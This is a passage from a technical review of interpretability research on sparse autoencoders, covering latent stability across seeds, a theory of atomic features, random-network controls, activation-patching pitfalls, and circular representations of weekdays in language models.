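If a dictionary's latents are the model's own, two dictionaries that differ only in their random seeds should contain the same latents, because the seed has nothing to do with the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only about 30% of latents were shared between seeds in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. Agreement between seeds tended to be higher for smaller dictionaries and smaller models.

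Match rates depend on the definition of a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls a latent "paired" if some latent in the other dictionary has a similarity to it above 0.7. It calls a latent "shared" only if it has the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, with a similarity above 0.7 in both.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used the looser test, but with many more seeds. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%. Most latents lay near one extreme or the other, so the team called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. They then repeated the measurement for three layers each of three models,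 with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents:

| Model | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34–48% | 3–22% |
| Pythia-160M | 32–63% | 5–47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48–68% | 0.5–4% |

With longer training, the share of unstable latents in the main GPT-2 set-up fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a large difference. With an L1 penalty, almost no latents were unstable and about 80% were stable, but the dictionary explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK dictionary with about the same number of active latents. So a high agreement rate may partly reflect a training method that limits what the dictionary can represent.

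The unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable latents more often tracked phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to". Even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones fire less often, the unstable latents had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

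The unstable latents' directions lay mostly within a smaller part of activation space that was similar from seed to seed, so these latents were not just noise. If many features share a few dimensions, several different sets of latents may describe that region about equally well, and the seed may determine which set the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features were confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but their latents for the features in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

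In GPT-2 this region is much larger. By the paper's measure, the unstable directions effectively span about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so dictionaries that share only this region agree much less than dictionaries that share individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that crowding may not explain every unstable latent.

The amount of training data also affects which latents a dictionary finds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, as training data increased from 5 to 25 to 50 million tokens, the share of latents that matched the reference under the stricter "shared" test rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK dictionaries, and from 28% to 41% to 47%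 for ReLU ones. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference with much less data, so good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary's latents would stay the same if it were trained on more data.

Without the similarity threshold, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents after only 5 million tokens. But many of these partners had little in common. In a ReLU dictionary, one latent for the word "average" had a partner that responded to mathematical formatting. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grow, but they assume that all optimal dictionaries contain the same latents, which is the point in dispute.

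Even a latent that reappears in every run may be a poor unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, though it did not compare seeds. It focused on the latents that contribute most to the total activation. In a typical dictionary, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input. The most dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret than others and more often had near-duplicates in the same dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found stable latents easier to describe on average, so this problem may be limited to a small group, but that group carries a disproportionate share of the activation.

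### A theory of atomic features

The most developed reply is that different dictionaries find different parts of the same list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start by assuming that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, with a list of M directions, called atoms, of which at most K are active at once. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. Two different combinations of up to K atoms then can't produce the same vector, because subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K atoms that cancels out.

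They first prove that the atoms are unique in a particular sense. Any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly needs at least K active latents, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M latents in total. The proof requires inputs that cover every combination of K atoms at independently varying strengths. This requirement excludes compound latents such as "blue square". A single direction can reproduce the sum of blue and square if each is only on or off, but it can't reproduce every mixture if their strengths vary independently.

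In practice, M is unknown and probably far larger than any dictionary. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a "recovery principle" for dictionaries with only m latents, where m is less than M. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms. A well-trained dictionary with the right number of active latents has a latent for atom i whenever

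pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition. The proof has four steps:

1. A dictionary could simply keep the m most common atoms. Its average error would then come only from the atoms it left out, and would be at most K·T(m). A well-trained dictionary must come within a constant factor of that.
2. If atom i is common enough, large errors on the inputs that contain it would exceed this limit. The dictionary must therefore reconstruct most combinations that include atom i accurately.
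3. As the strengths of the K atoms in such a combination vary, their sum fills a region with K dimensions. The dictionary might use different latents in different parts of the region. But sparse combinations of latents can't nearly cancel either, so similar activations must have similar latent values, and some small part of the region must rely on a single set of K latents. These latents span almost the same space as the atoms.
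4. Different combinations that include atom i have only that atom in common. For example, "tree" and "sidewalk" span one plane, "tree" and "car" span another, and the two planes meet along the direction for "tree". The planes spanned by the corresponding latents must meet along nearly the same line, so one latent must point along it.

The last step fails if two atoms always occur together, so the theorem requires that, in every pair of atoms, each sometimes appears without the other. A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a "child" atom such as "dog" is active only when its "parent", such as "pet", is. A large enough dictionary then has a latent for the parent and one for each child. Each latent fires on the same inputs as its atom, although its direction may differ from the atom's.

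The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the atom ranked i falls as 1/iᵅ, with α above 1, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows in proportion to m^(1−1/α). With α = 2, a dictionary must be four times as large to guarantee twice as many atoms. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law with α close to 1. If atom frequencies did too, the theorem would guarantee almost no atoms. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than the guaranteed minimum, and they suspect that a stronger theorem is possible.

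### Testing the predictions

The recovery principle predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data will share the latents common in both datasets, and that large dictionaries will contain both broad and narrow concepts. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

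In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a match in every larger dictionary. When dictionaries of 16,384 latents were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched. The equivalent figure for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, was at most 15% and usually about 1%, so similarities between the collections do not fully explain the overlap.

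For the third prediction, they looked for latents that identified known categories: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. On average, the best latents did so most accurately in the two largest dictionaries, at every level of each hierarchy. The Gemini latent for words starting with "a" shows how a broad concept can disappear and return. The table gives the share of words on which it fired, by their first two letters:

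| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions included part of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. In their "pet" example, a dictionary with room for only one latent does best with a general pet latent. With two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

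Dictionary size is only part of the explanation. The smaller dictionaries also had fewer active latents, 32 per text compared with 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared, which suggests that splitting in these dictionaries came mainly from allowing too few active latents. Their account of molecules is also partly circular. They treated the largest dictionary's latents as the atoms when they broke down the smaller dictionaries, so the analysis can't show that those latents are indivisible.

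### How far the results conflict

The papers' measurements conflict less than their titles suggest. Peng and colleagues also retrained three Gemini dictionaries with new seeds, and 92% of latents matched with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. The finding that about 70% of latents persist in all larger dictionaries also comes from a favourable size. With 32,768 latents, the share was 48% for Gemini and 39% for Nemotron.

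Differences in matching criteria explain part of the remaining gap. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions in these tests, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match, as did Ghosh and colleagues. Requiring latents to pair one-to-one made little difference, at least in GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches without that requirement.

The frequency of latents explains more. In the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. Unstable latents in GPT-2 are also rarer. An agreement rate gives every latent equal weight, so a large dictionary with many rare latents can score poorly even if it contains all the common ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' results also fit the idea of a growing shared list. In all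 three Gemma layers, the stable share fell as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, but the number of stable latents grew by a factor of about 3 to 3.6.

The theory does not explain all of the instability. It assumes that small groups of atoms never come close to cancelling out, but features crowded into a few dimensions can cancel out. In the artificial data with 20 features in one plane, any three are linearly dependent, so the guarantee does not apply. If real models store some features this way, larger dictionaries may never converge on a single set of directions for them. Because the constant C is unknown, the theory also doesn't predict how many latents should match, so it is hard to say what agreement rate would be evidence against the theory.

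The two sides also studied different kinds of model. A generative model's later layers compute with the residual stream, whereas an embedding model's vector is its final output. Persistent latents in embedding vectors are evidence about how a model stores information, but they don't show that it reasons with the same units. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. The seed studies already suggest that dictionaries for generative models share a large core of common latents, but a complete inventory would also need the rare ones, where dictionaries overlap least.

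## Do the features belong to the model or to its data?

A latent could reappear in every dictionary trained on a model and still not be a variable that the model computes with. A layer's activations come from text that has its own structure, and an SAE may reliably find that structure whether or not the model's next steps use it. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this as a general objection to decomposing a layer's activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations, from features of the model, which give the simplest account of how the model computes each step from the one before. SAE training optimises for something close to the first and is not guaranteed to find the second.

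### Structure that the model doesn't use

Suppose a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and in all its training data the points (x, y) lie on a complicated curve. The network processes the two numbers as if they were unrelated. Its activations still trace out a version of the curve, so a dictionary will describe the curve even though no later step depends on it. Real text contains far more regularities than a model of limited size can learn to use, and many of the unused ones probably appear in its activations in the same way.

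A layer's own calculations can also create structure that the model doesn't use. Suppose an MLP layer approximates x² with ten neurons. Its output is the dot product w·a, where a is the list of ten activations and w is the list of output weights. Only the part of a along w affects the output, so changes in the nine directions perpendicular to w have no effect. But as x varies, a follows a bent path through the ten dimensions, and an SAE has to reconstruct the whole path. Each of its latents will probably cover a stretch of the path, and none of them needs to point along w.

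In a real model, many such calculations would overlap. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. A latent trained on this layer might fire only on text relevant to one function, and so look interpretable, while pointing mostly in directions that later layers do not use.

Even when the model uses a structure, the dictionary may divide it differently than the model does. An SAE with 500 latents could cut a curve into 500 short segments, while later layers read the same curve through 100 directions that are coarse along most of its length and fine in a few important places. In GPT-2, SAEs trained on the input to the first block do learn latents that split a curve into segments. The model uses that curve to store each token's position in the text.

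Several researchers who replied to Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted these examples but thought that information about a latent's effects would largely solve the problem. This information solves the x² example completely, because the output is w·a and its gradient with respect to the activations is w, the direction we wanted. End-to-end SAEs apply the same idea during training by penalizing changes in the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activations, much like the added penalty in Gemma Scope 2. Transcoders use a layer's output as well as its input.

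Chughtai and Bushnaq see these methods as steps in the right direction but doubt that current versions handle all of their examples. If an MLP layer only rotates the plane that contains the unused curve, a transcoder must still reproduce the curve in the layer's output, so it will learn latents for the curve's segments. They also point out that if finding the features requires information about later steps, then activations alone are not enough. They prefer to decompose the weights.

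### Red squares and giraffes

The sparsity penalty can itself push a dictionary away from the model's variables. Suppose a model represents objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Each of the six properties has its own direction, all of them perpendicular and of length one, and an object's vector is the sum of its colour and its shape. Later layers read colour and shape separately. Two dictionaries would reconstruct every object exactly:

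| | Separate latents | Compound latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for a red square | "red" and "square" | "red square" |
| Entries in the dictionary | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Activations | 1 and 1 | √2 |
| L1 penalty per object | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |

The compound latent fires at √2 because two perpendicular arrows of length one add up to an arrow of length √2, while the latent's own direction has a length of one. Its penalty is 29% lower than the combined penalty for separate colour and shape latents, so an SAE with room for nine latents will tend to learn the compounds, even though the model computes with colour and shape. Weakening the penalty doesn't reverse this preference. Counting active latents instead of adding up their activations strengthens it, because the compound needs one active latent instead of two.

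A limit on dictionary size, by contrast, favors separate latents. With five properties that each have ten possible values, separate latents need 50 entries and compounds need 100,000. This fits Leask and colleagues' finding that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of latents from smaller ones. Chughtai and Bushnaq claim that we can't tell from the activations which description the later layers use, because both dictionaries fit the same nine vectors perfectly. They don't claim that SAEs always learn compounds. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, because these properties are either on or off.

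One reply is that both descriptions are correct at different levels, and the compound one is still useful. Suppose a later neuron takes input only from the direction for red. Removing the "red square" latent from a red square lowers the neuron's input by 1, as does removing "red circle" from a red circle or "red triangle" from a red triangle. Removing any of the other six latents has no effect. A researcher who tested all nine could conclude that the neuron responds to red, whatever the shape. On this view, a reliable list of the concepts a model represents would be a great achievement even if the model combined or divided them differently.

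The critics answer that the same defence would work for raw neurons. Neuron activations describe a layer without error, and a researcher could in principle work out the model's variables from them too. A decomposition is supposed to do that work. The wrong level of description can also give wrong predictions. If the SAE's training data contained no blue circles, the compound dictionary has no latent for them. It also can't represent them by combining other latents, because latent activations are never negative and every latent that adds blue also adds a square or a triangle. The model itself could still represent blue circles, because it has separate directions for blue and circle.

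Bushnaq makes a similar point with an imaginary model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the request and summarize it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. Its next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the later layers, with far more than fifty latents, would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". But no step in those layers is specific to giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the model would draw one even if it had never seen a unicorn in training, and a researcher who knew only the SAE's animal latents would have no reason to expect this.

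Bushnaq argues more broadly that good summary variables are often not sparse. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas partly because both always have a value and can occur in any combination. A method that looks for variables that are usually zero will tend to miss variables like these.

The animal model, however, performs a single task that needs only fifty numbers. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, and each passage involves only a few of them. It may need to track tail length in one passage and the mood of a Latin verb in another, but rarely both in the same one. Variables that are always in use within a task are therefore still rare across all text. A dictionary must also divide its latents among the tasks, so using fifty for an animal's attributes may be better than using a thousand for individual species. These differences make the problem less severe for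 language models, but the outcome again depends on the size of the dictionary.

### What SAEs find in random networks

If latents can come from structure in the text, an SAE should also find interpretable latents in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

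- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the output matrix kept;
- a control that used the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

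Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each dictionary. Using only a description, it then predicted whether the latent had fired on highlighted tokens in a passage. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Training some of the dictionaries on ten times as much text, or changing their size, gave similar results.

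Random weights can preserve sparse structure. Suppose an input x = Dz is built from sparse features z, whose directions are the columns of a matrix D. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives (WD)z, which contains the same features at the same strengths along new directions. A transformer also has nonlinearities and attention, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random MLPs preserved the sparsity of their inputs and sometimes increased it.

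The structure that survives in a random transformer seems to be mostly the identity of each token. The control removed token identity, and its scores collapsed. Latents from the random models also tended to fire on just one token or a few. One fired on "small", and the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size. Another fired on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". In deeper layers, latents from the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had descriptions that scored well. None of the random models had latents with both properties.

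The study therefore undermines a common argument for latents more than the latents themselves. A high average description score doesn't show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. But a random network would be very unlikely to produce a latent like Claude 3 Sonnet's for errors in code. Bricken and colleagues also found that scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and earlier work on chess found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

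*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the reverse control, which leaves the language model unchanged and fixes parts of the SAE at random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed close to their random starting points, yet the dictionary explained only about 6% less variance than a fully trained SAE of the same kind. So good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary's directions match the model's.

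*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should run such controls routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some appeared significant by chance. The paper proposes applying an interpretability method to a trained network and to B networks with the relevant structure randomized. If r of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

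p = (1 + r)/(B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper tests this on probes, with 100 random networks for each task. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. This is presumably because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and words like "awful" are informative by themselves. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random versions only at the middle layers.

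A third test used a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was significant by the final layers. So the trained layers added geographical information, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. If the probe had been compared only with guessing, all of that information would have seemed to come from the layers.

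These controls test whether training produced a structure, but not whether the trained model uses it. A model may learn something in one layer that later layers don't use, so testing for use requires interventions.

### Effects by an unintended route

A common intervention is activation patching. Researchers run a model on one prompt, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another prompt. If the output changes to suit the first prompt, the inserted activations probably carried the relevant information. To test a single direction v, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along it. If h is the original activation, h′ is the one from the other prompt, and v has a length of one, the patched activation is

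h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that patching activations along a direction can produce exactly the expected change in output even when the model doesn't use that direction. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number x it receives. Units 1 and 3 copy x, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 has no connection to the output, so the output comes entirely from unit 3.

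Now let v be the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

1. The original activation is (1, 0, 1), and the one from the other input is (5, 0, 5).
2. Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Multiplying this difference by v gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

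The network behaves as if its input were 5, even though the patch didn't change unit 3. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from unit 1 and used it to activate unit 2, which is never active in normal operation. Ablation has the same problem. Removing the component along v when the input is 1 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the smallest GPT-2 model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave some milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced this to attention heads that pass on which name came first, and had found no significant role for the MLP layer between them. The team searched that MLP layer, and the residual stream after it, for a direction that encoded the order of the names. They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders and measured how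 much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

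Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, yet patching one direction within the layer weakened it by nearly half. This happened because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything, like unit 1 in the small network. When the team removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream passed a similar test, with its effect falling only to 127.5%.

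Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as an ordinary fact about representations spread over many neurons, since activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores. They also argue that the test rejects correct answers. When they removed the disconnected part of unit 3's own direction in the three-unit network, the patched output dropped from 5 to 1.8.

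The patching formula requires rescaling the remaining part of the direction to length one, which that calculation doesn't do. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because the network's output depends on only one direction and what remains of either vector must point along it. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

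Wu and colleagues consider that evidence weak, since the patch in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, while patches in their own work on another model succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both Wu and colleagues' reply and the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. That version presents the effect as strongest when researchers fit a direction to a small dataset, and describes patches in the residual stream as safer.

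Richer sets of interventions can rule out some mistaken explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of two units that both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off just one unit doesn't change the output, so each unit alone looks like a complete explanation. Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that this unit affects it too. But this also puts the network in a state that no real input produces, which is how the misleading patches get their effect. Researchers therefore need some independent knowledge of the route through which an intervention acts.

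### Reading a latent's role from the weights

The weights can give evidence of what a latent means without any sample of text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the directions of latents with the parts of the model that write to and read from the residual stream. A latent's encoder direction shows which token embeddings would activate it, and its decoder direction shows which output tokens it would make more likely. They counted a latent as having a token-level meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

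By this test, an average of 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B promoted a coherent group of output tokens. The share was high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents that recognized input tokens were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. The share of latents that promoted output tokens rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. Gemma's early and late layers look alike because Gemma, unlike Llama, uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens.

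The percentages are not estimates of how many latents are meaningful. Liu and Deng set each of the three cut-offs at the median for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so different cut-offs would give different percentages. A latent can also fail the test because its meaning is too abstract to appear in a list of similar tokens.

They then checked the predictions by ablation. Removing a latent that passed the test changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing another latent of similar size that was active at the same position changed that token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13.

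Many latents also seemed to control attention. An attention head compares a "query" from one position with a "key" from each position it could read, and takes most of its information from the best matches. Liu and Deng calculated the queries and keys that each latent would produce in the next layer and selected latents that strongly influenced a few matches. Removing one that acted through queries changed the predicted part of the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much, at the median, as removing a comparable latent. For keys, the ratio was 9 to 37. In the Gemma models, latents without a token-level meaning tended to participate more in attention, so some latents that are hard to describe may still have a specific function.

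This is a good answer to the worry about unused structure, at least for the latents tested. The weights implied a specific effect by a specific route, and the effect appeared. The tests covered only latents already selected using the weights, on the prompts where they fired most strongly, so they don't show how many of a dictionary's latents have such a role. They also can't show whether the model uses a compound feature or only the properties that make it up. In a model that computes with colour and shape separately, a "red square" latent would pass all these tests, because removing it removes both red and square, which later layers use.

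## Is a concept a single direction?

A latent describes a concept with one direction and one number, its activation. Some concepts don't obviously fit that format. The day of the week has seven values in a repeating order, and a count of characters can have many more. If a model represents such a quantity in two or more dimensions, a dictionary needs several latents to describe it, and none of them alone is the variable the model uses.

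Whether this would refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of "Toy Models of Superposition", acknowledged that the earlier paper's definition had mixed up two claims. One is that every feature has a single dimension. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah considers much more important and breaks down into two tenets:

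- Composition is addition: to represent several features at once, a model adds up their vectors.
- Intensity is length: the stronger a feature is, or perhaps the more confident the model is that it is present, the longer its vector.

A feature with several dimensions can satisfy both tenets. If its values lie on a circle, each value has its own ray from zero through that value's point. Moving along a ray changes the intensity, and moving between rays changes the value. A probe or steering vector for one value still works, because each ray acts like a one-dimensional feature. But there are infinitely many rays and no reason to prefer some over others, so a list of one-dimensional features has no natural length. Olah expected most interpretability methods to work despite this. If the two tenets failed, however, it would be "back to the drawing board", and even the meaning of a model's weights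 would be an open question again.

### Weekdays on a circle

If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, we can place day k on a circle at the angle 2πk/7, which gives it the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Neighbouring days are about 51.4° apart, and Sunday is next to Monday. To go forward n days, we rotate by 2πn/7. Thursday is day 3, at 154.3°. Adding four days rotates it another 205.7° to 360°, which is Monday. On a straight line, the same sum would give day 7, which the model would need another step to turn into day 0. Neither coordinate is much use alone. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same cosine.

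Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without searching for weekdays in particular (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents pointing in similar directions, so they grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and looked for groups that did not break down into simpler features. A two-dimensional feature breaks down if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The points in these groups varied most in intensity, so the shape was closer to a cone than a circle, as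 Olah's description of rays would suggest.

To see whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10 even though it has both circles, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

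Engels and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's token to the circle. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts, so only two numbers carried information about the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane the team had found by grouping latents worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in that plane made the new answer score 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When the team tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer seemed to depend on the angle.

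These edits are good evidence that the models read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the models add days by rotating it.

### A ring or seven spokes?

Olah suggested testing whether a circle is one continuous feature or a set of separate ones by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that, in Mistral, adding "very early" or "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbour. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in *Spokes, not a Ring* but concluded that it doesn't represent the time of day.

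Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. When they varied the clock time in sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. The largest shift within the plane was 6.3°, similar to the shifts caused by irrelevant phrases like "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by at most about a minute. A step of the same size outside the plane, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

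The space between days seems to be empty in other respects too. When Gupta and colleagues moved the layer 2 activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. The regions where small changes had the least effect extended inwards and outwards from the seven days like spokes. An earlier experiment found that the output changed smoothly, but it moved the activation at layer 28, where the model has little computation left to do.

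Two of the team's results agree well with Olah's tenets. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the circle towards the other day. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain, as expected if length represents confidence. The team also took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced it with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly moved all seven points together without rotating them, as expected if the model adds the day to its context. Subtracting this shared movement reduced the spread within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

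On this evidence, the weekdays look like seven one-dimensional features packed into a plane in calendar order, much like the pentagon of five features in the toy model. That makes them a weak counterexample even to the claim that features are one-dimensional. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous quantity such as colour would behave differently. They also found that the scores for weekday names account for much of the sevenfold pattern in the output.

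The rotation is also in doubt. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and others, who concluded that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. So a model may store days on a circle but do the arithmetic another way.

### Counts and beliefs

The length of a line of text is a better candidate for a continuous feature. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model must track how many characters the current line contains, but it receives tokens of varying length instead of characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up the token lengths and represents the total as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. A second curve represents the line width. Researchers call a curve or surface used in this way a feature manifold.

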